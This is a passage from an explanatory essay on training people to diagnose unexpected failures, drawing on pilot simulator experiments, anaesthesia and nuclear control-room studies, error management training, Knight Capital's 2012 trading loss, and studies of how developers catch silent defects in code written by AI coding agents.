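Of the eight pilots in the predictable group who missed the runway, four landed somewhere else and four lost control in the air. Three pilots in this group added power when they lost control of the roll, which is the mistake the practice should have taught them to avoid.

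This is a large difference for such a small experiment. Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.005 for the landings, and it would have stayed below 0.05 even if one more pilot in the varied group had missed the runway. Both groups did about equally well in a separate test of steering precision, so better handling skills do not explain the varied group's advantage. With ten pilots in each group, the size of the benefit is still very uncertain.

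One pilot in the varied group abandoned the take-off when the engine began to lose power. This was sound because the researchers had taught pilots to stop if an engine failed below 80 knots, and this one began to fail at 55. They told the pilot to start again and continue this time, so one of the ten had already seen the first failure.

### A principle or a general skill

The pilots' ratings suggest that the varied group understood the situation better. But the pilots gave these ratings at the end of the session, and a pilot who has just landed safely will probably feel that she understood what was happening.

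The time pilots took to name the faults is a more direct measure of diagnosis, and it did not differ significantly between the groups. The measure is also incomplete, since eight of the 20 pilots never correctly named the rudder failure aloud, either because they did not identify it or because they said nothing. Five of them were in the varied group, so at least four pilots landed on the runway without having named one of the two faults. They may have been too busy to speak, or they may have known how power and speed would affect the aircraft without knowing exactly which part had failed.

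The researchers also gave the pilots an unrelated surprise just before the main test. From take-off, the airspeed reading fell one knot further below the true speed every second. This is much closer to the problem the crew of Air France 447 faced. The aircraft might really have been slowing down, or the instrument might have been wrong, and a pilot could tell which by comparing the airspeed reading with the nose angle, the rate of climb, the feel of the controls or the ground speed.

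Varied practice made no clear difference with the faulty instrument. Pilots in the varied group took an average of 118 seconds to name the fault, compared with 136 for the others (p = 0.26), and rated their understanding slightly lower, at 3.00 compared with 3.30. If varied practice had made pilots generally better at interpreting anomalies, it should have helped here. It helped only where they could use what they had practised, which was the relationship between power, speed and control.

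The experiment is therefore evidence only that pilots can transfer a particular principle. This result is still valuable, and better than a drill would give, because the pilots applied the principle to a combination of failures and a landing they had never practised. But Bainbridge hoped for more when she recommended teaching general strategies for faults nobody has thought of.

The experiment can't rule out some general benefit, however. The researchers included the faulty instrument to check that the groups were otherwise alike, not to look for a general skill. Only nine pilots in each group gave usable times, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 15 seconds slower for the varied group to about 50 seconds faster. Half an hour of practice on two kinds of failure may also be too little to build a general skill.

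There is some evidence that people differ in such a skill. NLR describes an experiment in which Kochan tested pilots with unexpected events in a Learjet that served as a flying simulator. Their knowledge of flying made no significant difference to how well they coped, but good judgement did, even among those with little expertise. This shows that some pilots already had better judgement than others, but not that anyone can teach it.

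We also don't know which part of the varied practice helped. When the wind, the timing and the failing side keep changing, a pilot may find it easier to notice what stays the same. When the failures are mixed, she can't assume the last solution will work again, so she has to match a solution to each problem. Withholding the explanation until after the first attempt lets her make a mistake and find out why. Three pilots in the varied group lost control of the roll during practice, which may have taught them a lot about low speed and high power. The difference in landings was still significant when the researchers left these three out, so their mistakes don't explain the whole effect.

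Every practice run included a failure, and the varied group knew that something would go wrong each time, so they never had to decide whether an odd movement was just a gust of wind. As in the Berlin experiments, we can't calculate d′, because nobody measured how often the pilots would have raised the alarm on a normal flight. Adding some uneventful runs to both the practice and the test would solve this with little extra effort.

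### A drill for the first seconds

Mike Gillen, a Boeing 737 captain at United Airlines, tried to give pilots time to think. In *A Study Evaluating if Targeted Training for Startle Effect can Improve Pilot Reactions* (2016), he tested 40 volunteer crews, each with a captain and a first officer. Every second crew received a briefing and simulator practice on scenarios that differed from those in the test.

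The training taught crews a sequence of callouts: bring the nose to the horizon, set the power to 80%, level the wings, and only then analyse what is wrong. In many situations, these settings will keep the aircraft flying while a pilot works out whether it is stalling or going too fast. Dodge's men at Mann Gulch had no way to hold the fire back while they thought.

Half the crews flew a scenario modelled on accidents such as Air France 447. The speed probes iced over at high altitude, the automatic flight system failed, a stall indication appeared briefly, and a fire bell rang. The other half flew towards Newark, where bad weather kept them waiting until they had about 55 minutes of fuel left. Then a landing-gear warning forced them to break off their approach.

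Jackman (2017) gives the scores in *Training for Startle*, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 3 meets the US standard for airline pilots. At high altitude, eleven trained crews averaged 3.72 and nine untrained crews 2.67. At low altitude, ten trained crews averaged 3.70 and ten untrained crews 2.60. The differences are large, about one and a half standard deviations in each scenario. All the crews eventually recovered.

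However, the trained crews had an extra hour in the simulator and the untrained crews did not, so part of the benefit may have come from the extra hour and not from the callouts. Giving the untrained crews an hour of ordinary practice would have made the comparison fairer. The crews had also volunteered and had just finished their recurrent training, so they may have been sharper than usual.

In the high-altitude scenario, identifying the problem was the most important predictor of a crew's score. This finding is partly circular, because a crew could earn the top score only by diagnosing the problem well, so it is limited evidence that interpretation decides whether crews succeed. The averages don't show whether training improved diagnosis, handling or both.

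Gillen also uses "startle" more broadly than NLR does. He defines it as what happens when a situation overwhelms a person's ability to think it through, causing impairment that lasts 30 to 90 seconds, much longer than the reflex. In the Newark scenario, the pressure built slowly as the fuel ran down, so it tested how people performed under stress and time pressure more than how they reacted to a shock. The bell in the other scenario is closer to startle in the strict sense. The training seemed to help equally in both, which suggests it did more than help people recover from a sudden noise.

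NLR and the Dutch airline KLM developed their own technique for managing startle and surprise, and tried it on 40 KLM pilots, also volunteers. They concluded that pilots who used it collected information more effectively after an unexpected event. A classroom session followed by coaching in the simulator worked better than the classroom session alone. The participants rated the course highly and felt more capable after it.

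Collecting more information is a good start, but some of the Berlin students opened every reading and still accepted a wrong diagnosis. We would learn more about how pilots interpret anomalies from a trial of the technique that included both real failures and harmless oddities and recorded what the pilots concluded about each.

### What regulators require

After Air France 447, the BEA asked EASA to ensure that training scenarios included the effects of surprise. It wanted crews to learn to work together after an unexpected event. It also recommended automatic responses to unexpected and highly emotional situations, which is closer to Gillen's callouts than to practice in diagnosis. In the summer of 2009, Air France had already added a simulator session on unreliable airspeed at take-off and in cruise, and on the approach to a stall. This filled the gap the accident had exposed, but it was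 still practice for a particular failure.

According to NLR, by 2018 EU rules for commercial airlines covered startle and surprise in three kinds of training. The first was crew resource management, the training in communication and teamwork that Putnam's workshop had wanted for firefighters. The second was evidence-based training, which airlines organise around the skills pilots need. The third was upset prevention and recovery training, in which pilots learn to avoid and correct dangerous aircraft orientations and speeds. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an advisory circular recommending realistic stall scenarios and practice with startle, but the BEA points out that such circulars are not binding.

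The European rules came before there was much evidence on how to meet them. NLR wrote in the same report that little was known about how to train airline pilots to manage startle and surprise effectively. An airline could meet a general requirement to address surprise by teaching pilots how it feels, by drilling a first response, or by varying the failures so that pilots have to diagnose them. These approaches train different abilities, and only the last gives pilots much practice in interpretation.

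Regulators also require pilots to pass standardised checks, which encourages predictable training. Standardising the checks lets examiners compare pilots fairly, but an airline that prepares its pilots for a known test has little reason to vary their practice. It may even think varied practice is failing. The varied group in Delft took longer to name the rudder failure throughout practice, and longer to name the engine failure the first time it happened during a low pass. An instructor who judged both courses by performance during practice would have chosen the one that left eight of ten pilots unable to land on the runway. Airlines could vary the training and still keep the checks standardised.

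They would also need to know how often to repeat it. The Delft pilots practised and were tested in a single session, whereas one of the process-control experiments left a week between the two. Jackman reports that Gillen called for research over longer intervals, and NLR found that its technique would need more repetition to remain effective. The BEA noted that safety planners assumed pilots would remember how to recognise and recover from a stall, though many would rarely encounter one after basic training. Forgetting is unlikely to be the whole explanation for what happened to the copilots of Air France 447, who had practised for unreliable airspeed within the previous six months, but it could fully explain why a pilot who had varied practice only once mishandled her first real failure ten years later.

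## Learning to abandon a wrong diagnosis

A pilot who meets an unfamiliar failure has to start from a guess about its cause, and the first guess is sometimes wrong. Varied practice may improve her guesses, but she also needs to notice when to give one up. In *Into the big muddy and out again*, Rudolph (2003) studied doctors who failed to do this. She defines fixation error as sticking to a single presumed diagnosis despite mounting signs that it is wrong.

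People can become fixated on a wrong diagnosis even while paying close attention. If a sign fits two explanations equally well, they count it in favour of the one they already believe, and they explain away signs that contradict it. Each time, they become a little more confident, and so more willing to explain away the next contradiction.

### Thirty-nine doctors and a blocked tube

*The Dynamics of Diagnosing* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2008) describes how Rudolph gave 39 doctors in advanced anaesthesia training the same emergency in a simulated operating theatre, with a full staff and a computer-controlled mannequin as the patient. In the scenario, the doctor takes over the anaesthesia of a 29-year-old woman who urgently needs her appendix removed. Soon the monitor shows her blood oxygen falling because the machine that breathes for her is not getting enough air into her lungs.

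The patient might be having an asthma attack, have a collapsed lung, or need more muscle relaxant, but some evidence contradicts each of these explanations. The actual cause is mucus that she has coughed into the breathing tube, partly blocking it. A little air still gets through, but not enough to keep her alive, and treating the other conditions brings no lasting improvement.

Rudolph recorded what the doctors said about their diagnoses, treatments and tests as they worked, and reviewed the video with them afterwards. She sorted the doctors into four patterns.

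| Pattern | Doctors | Solved the breathing problem | Diagnoses considered (average) | Times they considered their favourite | Different treatment steps per diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Fixated | 11 | 0 | 3.8 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| Jumping between diagnoses | 17 | 0 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 1.5 |
| Adaptive | 9 | 7 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 3.6 |

The stalled doctors could hardly think of a diagnosis and did almost nothing. The fixated ones quickly chose a plausible but wrong diagnosis and kept returning to it, often repeating the same treatment step. The largest group jumped from one diagnosis to the next without testing any thoroughly, which Rudolph calls diagnostic vagabonding. Only the nine adaptive doctors found the blockage.

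The doctors who jumped between diagnoses considered more possibilities than the adaptive doctors did, as the usual advice against fixation recommends, but none of them solved the problem. The adaptive doctors differed mainly in how far they followed each diagnosis through.

These results concern interpretation directly, since Rudolph recorded what the doctors thought was wrong. However, she developed the four patterns from the same 39 people, after revising her original theory and some of her measures. She partly defined the patterns by how many diagnoses and steps each doctor went through, so the differences in those columns are unsurprising. Another emergency might produce a different mix of patterns. For example, a doctor who jumps between diagnoses when the cause is obscure might fixate when one explanation looks obvious.

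### How a wrong treatment can reveal the right diagnosis

Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 70% chance that the patient has asthma and a 30% chance that the tube is blocked. She gives a drug that opens the airways. She expects it to bring lasting improvement within a few minutes in 80% of asthma attacks, but in only 10% of cases where the tube is blocked. If the patient doesn't improve, the chance of asthma should fall to 34%:

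0.7 × 0.2 ÷ (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.34

These numbers are invented, but they show how treating the wrong condition can expose the mistake. A fixated doctor sees the same lack of improvement and decides the drug needs longer. If she now thinks 70% of asthma attacks would fail to respond this quickly, her confidence in asthma drops only to 64%. A strong belief can reasonably outweigh weak evidence, but she has used her belief to decide how weak the evidence is. A doctor who switches to a diagnosis of collapsed lung before the drug has had time to work never gets this evidence.

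*The dynamics of action-oriented problem solving* (Rudolph, Morrison and Carroll, 2009) describes a computer model of this process. In the model, a doctor has a leading diagnosis and works through the standard steps for treating it. Each completed step produces evidence, and if the diagnosis is wrong, that evidence counts against it. But the more plausible the diagnosis seems to her, the less weight she gives the evidence. Meanwhile, an alternative seems more plausible the longer the problem persists. If it becomes more plausible to her than the leading diagnosis, she switches to it and starts a new set of steps.

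In the main simulations, the first three diagnoses were wrong and the fourth was right. When the simulated doctor's belief in a diagnosis moderately affected how she weighed evidence, she rejected the first three and kept the fourth. When the effect was strong, she never abandoned the first. When it was weak, she rejected even the correct diagnosis, because another came to seem more likely before the confirming evidence arrived. A doctor therefore needs enough confidence in a diagnosis to keep testing it. Working faster also kept some simulated doctors from switching too early, because the evidence came sooner.

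Morrison and colleagues built the model to reproduce Rudolph's patterns, so its success is weak support for the theory. They acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same patterns and that they had too little data to choose between them. The model also assumes that acting on a wrong diagnosis always produces evidence against it. The misleading stall warning on Air France 447 shows that this isn't always true.

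Morrison and colleagues warn that teaching people to avoid fixation may make them more likely to jump between diagnoses. Jumping was already the more common failure in Rudolph's study, where 17 doctors did it and 11 fixated. According to the theory, a course that only taught doctors to doubt their first idea would lower the amount of evidence they need before abandoning any diagnosis, right or wrong. To get better at telling right diagnoses from wrong ones, they also need to learn to finish a test and read its result.

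### Nuclear crews whose procedures did not fit

Nuclear control room crews have written emergency procedures that tell them what to check and do at each step. *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (Roth, Mumaw and Lewis, 1994) examined how much they still need to diagnose for themselves, using simulated accidents that the procedures did not fully cover. Up to eleven crews at each of two plants faced two of these accidents during regular retraining, giving 38 runs to analyse.

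In one accident, the plant loses the water supply that its steam generators need to carry heat away from the reactor. The crew's efforts to restore the supply also cool the water around the reactor. This lowers the pressure and water level in the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the reactor's water under pressure. A relief valve on the pressuriser is also leaking, and at first the leak has the same two effects.

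Later, the water level rises while the pressure keeps falling, a steam bubble forms in the reactor vessel, and the relief tank, which collects whatever escapes through the valve, begins to fill. Cooling can't explain these signs, and the crews' procedures did not cover how to find the leak.

At the first plant, five of eight crews found the fault. All eight noticed the rising level and the trouble in the relief tank, but the other three failed to connect this important evidence. One of the three blamed a closed drain line, which looks like fixation, since a closed line might have explained the rising level but not the steam bubble. Another crew noticed all the main signs but suggested a separate cause for each and tested none of them, which is closer to what Rudolph calls jumping.

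A more successful crew looked for a single cause. The supervisor reasoned that the leak had to be at the top of the pressuriser, where the steam is. Another crew member suggested closing the block valve, which shuts off the line to the relief valve, to see whether the relief valve was leaking. They closed it, and the pressure in the relief tank stopped rising. The exchange took about five minutes.

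Acting helped this crew because the result of closing the valve would depend on whether the relief valve was leaking. But crews also switched on heaters, started pumps and closed drains to restore the pressure and level, and each change made it harder to work out what the readings should have been. Weick described this dilemma, but Morrison and colleagues' model leaves it out.

The second plant's version of the accident came close to testing whether crews could tell a leak from cooling, because some crews still had the leak and others had already stopped it by closing the block valve. Cooling alone could push the readings low enough to look like a leak. Seven crews reached a step that called for emergency water injection if the pressure fell below a set level. All seven blamed the low pressure on cooling and skipped the step. Five were right, but two still had a leaking valve, so the crews'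 decisions at this step did not distinguish a leak from cooling. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the only crews who still had a leak were those who had already failed to spot it.

Roth and colleagues also saw three crews follow the wrong branch of a procedure and correct themselves within two steps. The procedure required them to confirm an automatic action that they knew had not occurred, so they went back and found where they had gone wrong. They could check the procedure against their understanding of the plant.

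The procedures would eventually have led even the crews who missed the leak to protect the reactor core, though only after conditions had become much worse. Roth and colleagues recommended training crews on scenarios that require them to distinguish the effects of cooling from those of a fault. This is a sensible response to what they observed, but they did not test whether such practice helps.

### Training that encourages mistakes

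Error management training gives learners a reason to pursue a wrong idea until they find out why it fails. They get basic information and then work on difficult tasks without step-by-step guidance, so they will almost certainly make mistakes. The trainer tells them to expect mistakes, with slogans such as "The more errors you make, the more you learn!" When they make one, the trainer reminds them to think about it but doesn't help them fix it.

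The idea is that people act on a mental model of how something works, and an error shows them where the model is wrong. Someone who has only followed correct instructions may never discover that she misunderstands why they work. Encouragement matters because people who see errors as failures may get frustrated and stop exploring.

Keith and Frese's *Effectiveness of Error Management Training* (2008) combines 24 studies with a total of 2,183 participants. Each study compared error management training with either step-by-step instruction or exploration without encouragement to make errors. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' average scores in standard deviations. It is different from d′, which measures discrimination.

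| Studies | Number | Advantage of error management training (d) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 24 | 0.44 |
| Measured performance during training | 4 | −0.15 (not significant) |
| Measured performance after training | 20 | 0.56 |
| Tested tasks similar to those practised | 13 | 0.20 |
| Tested tasks that needed new solutions | 11 | 0.80 |
| Used tasks with clear feedback | 17 | 0.56 |
| Used tasks with unclear feedback | 7 | 0.19 (not significant) |

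The advantage was four times as large on new kinds of task as on tasks like the ones people had practised. This is encouraging for overseers, who can't practise every anomaly in advance. The result is also consistent with the Delft experiment, in which the better training looked worse while the pilots were still practising.

The size of the gap is less certain. Different studies tested the two kinds of task, and those that tested new tasks averaged 49 participants, compared with 127 for the others. Small studies often report larger effects because researchers are more likely to publish them if the results are striking, although Keith and Frese reduced this problem by including 11 unpublished studies. When a study had tests of different difficulty, they also counted only the hardest, where they expected the training to help most.

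Keith's dissertation, *Self-regulatory processes in error management training*, avoids the first of these problems by making the comparison within one experiment. People who had learned to avoid errors did better during training, but those who had learned from errors did better on new tasks. The difference between practised and new tasks is therefore probably real, even if 0.80 is too high an estimate for new tasks.

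Almost all of this evidence is about task performance rather than interpretation. In 21 of the 24 studies, people learned to use software or search databases, and in the other three they used decision-making simulations on a computer. Researchers typically counted the tasks people completed or the errors they made. Someone who can format an unfamiliar document may understand the program better or may just have become more persistent. Keith and Frese also found no studies that measured performance at work.

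They describe one experiment, outside the 24, that comes closer to interpretation. Joung and colleagues trained firefighters with stories based on real incidents. One group read stories in which the person in charge made mistakes, such as underestimating the resources needed, while the other read success stories. The group that had read about mistakes then identified more problems in new scenarios than the other group did. This suggests that people can learn from someone else's errors, which matters where making their own would be dangerous. But people who have just read about mistakes may also find fault with sound decisions. To rule this out, researchers would need to count wrong criticisms as well as correct ones.

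### When exploration teaches the wrong lesson

Two of the 24 studies clearly favoured training that aims to prevent errors. In one, people learning to search an electronic database did better with step-by-step guidance than by exploring (d = −0.73). A beginner may not know whether the records she finds are relevant or whether a better search would have found more, so she could easily conclude that a poor method works. In the other study, which used a decision-making simulation, people told to avoid errors did better than those encouraged to make them (d = −0.50).

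Trainee doctors could learn a wrong rule in the same way. Suppose a patient with a partly blocked tube happens to improve briefly just after the trainee gives an asthma drug. If the exercise stops there, the trainee may remember the case as asthma that she treated successfully. Letting her explore for longer wouldn't help unless somebody showed her the mucus in the tube.

Keith and Frese expected error management training to work only when the task gave clear feedback. The average benefit was larger for tasks with clear feedback than for those without, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.08). The two raters who classified the studies agreed less closely on the clarity of feedback than on the other features, though their agreement was still good. Poor feedback may also make other kinds of training less effective.

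Exploration also takes time and effort. Keith and Frese note that direct instruction may work as well, and more quickly, when people only need to learn one particular procedure. It makes more sense to teach a new control-room operator directly what the pressuriser does, and save exploration for faults where she has to choose between explanations.

### Debriefing a crew that missed the leak

If the task doesn't show people their mistakes, an instructor can do so in a debriefing. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples and found an average effect of d = 0.67. If scores follow a normal curve, the average person or team that debriefs would do better than about three-quarters of those that don't. This result doesn't mean that debriefing works better than error management training, because Keith and Frese compared one kind of training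 with another, whereas the debriefing studies used control groups.

The debriefing result is also about performance in general. A team may do better after a debriefing because its members divide the work more sensibly or speak up sooner, without getting any better at diagnosis. To improve interpretation, the debriefing probably has to cover what people believed and why.

The nuclear crew saw all the main signs of the leak but never connected them. An instructor using this case could start by asking what the crew saw, and in what order, before letting anyone explain it. The pressuriser was 75% full and the level was rising. The pressure was falling, and the water in the reactor was close to boiling. Then the pressure in the relief tank rose sharply, and its safety disc burst.

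Next she would ask how they had interpreted this. They had thought steam forming somewhere in the system was pushing up the water level. They had wondered whether a relief valve had let water into the tank, and later whether a seal had failed. The instructor should play back the recording at this point so that nobody has to rely on memory.

She would then ask what else could have explained the signs. Steam escaping through a leaking valve at the top of the pressuriser would account for all the main ones. The pressure falls, the water near the reactor begins to boil and pushes up the level in the pressuriser, and the escaping steam goes into the relief tank.

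Finally, she would ask what check would have distinguished between the explanations. The operators would have learned little from looking at the water level again, since they already had an explanation for the rise. They would have learned much more by closing the block valve and watching the relief tank. If the pressure in the tank stopped rising, the steam was coming through that line. Otherwise, they would have to look elsewhere. The disc burst about three minutes after the operator reported the level at 75%, so the check might have come too late to prevent that, but closing the valve could still have stopped the leak.

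A debriefing can also show that a crew misunderstood a rule rather than the state of the plant. When instructors in Roth and colleagues' study talked to the eight crews at the first plant, six said they had believed they could not start emergency injection until the plant met a specific criterion, but a note in the procedure allowed them to start it earlier if conditions got worse. Without the debriefing, an observer might have concluded that these crews didn't realise how bad things were.

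After this debriefing, the crew will probably suspect the relief valve whenever the pressure falls. The instructor should therefore give them another run in which the valve works properly and cooling alone causes the low readings. They may still want to close the block valve as a check, but when that changes nothing, they should stop blaming the relief valve.

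## How speed and opacity limit what practice can teach

An instructor can pause a simulated plant while the crew argues about a leaking valve, then tell them what was wrong, but a real plant keeps running and there is no instructor who already knows the fault. The benefit of practice therefore depends partly on how fast the overseer's system can do harm and how much of its workings she can see.

### Complexity and coupling

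The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote the classic account of both problems, *Normal Accidents* (1984), after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve had stuck open and was letting water escape from the reactor's cooling system. Its light on the control panel went out when the system sent the signal to close, whether or not the valve had closed. Meanwhile the water level in the pressuriser was rising. The operators had learned in training not to let the pressuriser fill up, so they cut back the emergency water that the reactor needed. More than two hours passed before anyone closed the block valve and stopped the leak.

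Perrow argued that some accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see or quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow one another so fast, and with so little slack, that people can't pause the process, isolate the faulty part or improvise a substitute. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since most mistakes can be fixed later, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant has both properties, so small faults will eventually combine faster than its staff can understand them. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare.

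Tightly coupled systems need people trained to carry out drilled responses at once, while complex systems need people who are free to stop and investigate. Perrow doubted that an organisation could do both. Researchers who study high-reliability organisations reply that aircraft carriers do, by following strict routines most of the time and deferring to whoever knows most when something odd happens. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody has a good way to measure complexity or coupling in advance, and it is easy to call a system complex once it has failed.

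### How much time an overseer has

An overseer can prevent serious harm only if

time to notice + time to interpret + time to act < time to serious harm

Suppose a leak makes the air in a space capsule dangerous after five minutes. If the operator notices the alarm after 20 seconds, takes two minutes to rule out a dead sensor and needs one minute for the repair, she has 100 seconds to spare. If the alarm fails and she notices the leak only after two and a half minutes, she will be too late, even if she interprets it correctly.

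Practice can shorten all three times on the left, but perhaps not by much. The Delft pilots took just over 20 seconds to name an engine failure, whichever way they had practised. An overseer can save more time by acting before she interprets. She might stop the system and diagnose it afterwards, or put it in a safe state while she thinks, as Gillen's callouts did for pilots. Engineers can also slow the system down to give her more time before serious harm occurs.

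The condition is a simplification, because harm often builds up gradually. When it does, acting late is still better than not acting, as long as the action doesn't make things worse.

### Knight Capital's forty-five minutes

On 1 August 2012, a software error cost Knight Capital more than $460 million. Knight was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The official account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets.

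Knight's order router was a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It still contained a feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the function that signalled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and did not retest the feature. In July 2012 its technicians installed new software that reused Power Peg's old on-switch. They meant to replace the old code on all eight servers, but one technician missed the eighth and nobody checked. The switch then started the new software on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth, where it no longer stopped when an order was complete. The case is a good example of Perrow's complexity because none of these steps did any harm on its own.

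At about 8:01 that morning, an internal system began sending staff emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The error was also ambiguous. A message that a long-abandoned feature is disabled sounds reassuring, and it might have been a harmless leftover, but it might also have meant that a server was still trying to run code that should have been removed. Staff had about 89 minutes to find out by comparing the software on the eight servers.

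When the market opened, Power Peg began processing 212 customer orders and kept sending new orders after it had filled the customers' orders. In about 45 minutes it made some 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Senior staff noticed large positions building up in one account as soon as trading began, but they could not quickly tell where the positions came from because the account collected them from several sources. Their monitoring tool also did not display the account's limit, and it lagged and gave inaccurate figures when trading was heavy.

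Knight's technology team searched for the problem while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked correctly. This was a sensible guess, since trouble that starts the day new software goes live often comes from that software. But the removal left the old code on all eight servers, and more customer orders set off Power Peg, another instance of Weick's dilemma of enactment. The SEC order does not record when the team made this change, so we can't tell how much of the loss it caused.

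The loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading. If we count $50 million as serious harm, the staff had about five minutes to notice, interpret and act. This is a rough guide, because the loss did not build up evenly and depended on the prices at which Knight later got rid of the shares. Five minutes is very little time to find code unused for nine years on one of eight servers, but it might well have been enough to disconnect the router without knowing the cause. The SEC found that Knight had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to do that.

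Knight had an earlier warning from a disaster rehearsal. In October 2011 it used test data in a weekend exercise, and one trading desk kept using the data when the market opened on Monday, which lost Knight nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not ask more broadly how its systems might send wrong orders.

The SEC argued that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event, which counts against Perrow's view that such accidents are unavoidable. But the SEC was judging in hindsight. It did not report in its order how many other automated emails the staff received that morning, and 97 messages are much easier to pick out once somebody knows what they meant. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

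### Symptoms far from their causes

Knight's staff could not watch the router work, so they had to infer what it was doing from account totals, emails and a monitoring screen. Richard Cook, a physician who studied safety in medicine and later in software, called the boundary between people and the running system the line of representation. People above the line read screens and type commands, while the code runs below it, where nobody can observe it directly. The light at Three Mile Island was also a representation, since it showed the signal sent to the valve rather than the valve's actual position.

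In software, a fault may also produce symptoms far from where it started. At one web company, the search function, the monitoring charts and the public website all slowed down before dawn. Some engineers blamed the memory cache, a store of frequently used data, because they got errors when connecting to it. A network engineer, who could see traffic figures the others could not, found that the link between the company's two data centres was full. Somebody then remembered that a change earlier that week had routed the backups across this link. The change did no harm until the weekly backup began, so the engineers had to connect that morning's symptoms to a decision made several days before.

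Cook worked on such cases with David Woods of Ohio State University. Their group's report, SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA*, traces this research back to Three Mile Island. In O'Reilly's *Richard Cook and David Woods on successful anomaly response*, Cook argues that people need to know how a system normally works as well as how it fails. Practice sessions that contain only failures teach half of this at best. An engineer who doesn't know how much traffic varies on an ordinary Tuesday can't tell whether today's peak is unusual.

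Woods adds that early signs are weak and easy to dismiss. He recalls that NASA's mission control, in its heyday, treated every discrepancy as an anomaly until somebody proved otherwise. This rule only requires people to check, so it need not make them more inclined to see failures everywhere. But Woods concedes that most discrepancies are probably noise. Mission control could investigate them because it had many specialists watching one spacecraft. A broker whose computers send routine error messages all day could follow the rule only if each check were quick.

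### Code that looks correct

AI agents plan and carry out tasks in several steps, such as writing a program and testing it. An agent's failure may look exactly like success, a difficulty that Knight's staff did not face once trading had begun.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. Participants could read and edit the agent's code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. The code for each task had to pass an automatic check before they could hand it in, and the researchers warned them that the check covered only basic functions. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it had a visible failure, which made the check fail and came with a comment explaining the problem. In the other two it had a silent defect, which the check did not catch.

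In one silent defect, a program that added up what each club member owed ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not have revealed this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero. That test serves the same purpose as the nuclear crew closing the block valve.

Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there were results. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They did something beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 tasks, but they often ran tests that could not have exposed the defect. In five cases they produced evidence that exposed the defect but, like some of the Berlin students, failed to see what it meant. Dissanayake and colleagues do not report confidence separately for these five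 cases, but since confidence was high in most misses, it was probably high in some of these too.

After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. Each person then did three more.

| What people did about silent defects | First round (36 tasks) | Second round (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required check | 33 | 32 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 18 | 22 |
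| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the defect, by any route | 10 | 18 |

This is some of the most relevant evidence on whether experience helps people who oversee AI interpret what they see. Participants checked no more often in the second round, but they recognised and fixed more defects, and both differences remained significant after adjustment for task difficulty. Part of the gain seems to come from reading the evidence better. Participants misread 4 of 15 revealing results in the first round and 1 of 20 in the second. With such small numbers, this drop could easily be chance (two-sided Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.14, treating the tasks as independent).

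The feedback may not have caused the improvement. No group did both rounds without it, so participants may just have got used to the tasks. One said that failing a task had made her suspect "a trap in the questions", which sounds more like suspicion than skill. The published results also don't include how often people wrongly changed correct code, so we can't calculate whether they got better at telling faulty code from correct code.

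A visible failure had at best a brief effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure briefly made people more alert. But if the effect had merely worn off, the success rate should have returned to about 39%, as it was for silent defects that came before the visible failure. Instead it fell to 9%, which suggests that something else was involved, perhaps harder tasks or bad luck. Only six people were in that group. In Berlin, by contrast, students who had met one wrong diagnosis kept checking thoroughly for two hours.

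Careful checking was also slow. People averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time went on the repair. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they caught it, presumably because they were reading or thinking, so counting keystrokes would be a poor way to measure oversight.

### Watching agents at work

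Few developers seem to supervise an agent during a run. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that most never looked at an agent's reasoning while it worked. They noticed trouble from rough cues, such as a run that took unusually long. Some found that correcting an agent halfway did not work, so they restarted it with new instructions. Developers did most of their oversight before the work, when they set limits and agreed a plan, or afterwards, when they reviewed the result.

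The reviewers found the work hard because they had not written the code. After each fix they requested, they had to review everything again in case the agent had changed other parts. They coped by taking shortcuts. Many treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct and assumed that the agent had followed its plan. One gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. That confidence is reasonable only if the agents tend to make different mistakes. People judging used-car prices in Mishra and colleagues' experiment also trusted agreement that gave them no useful information.

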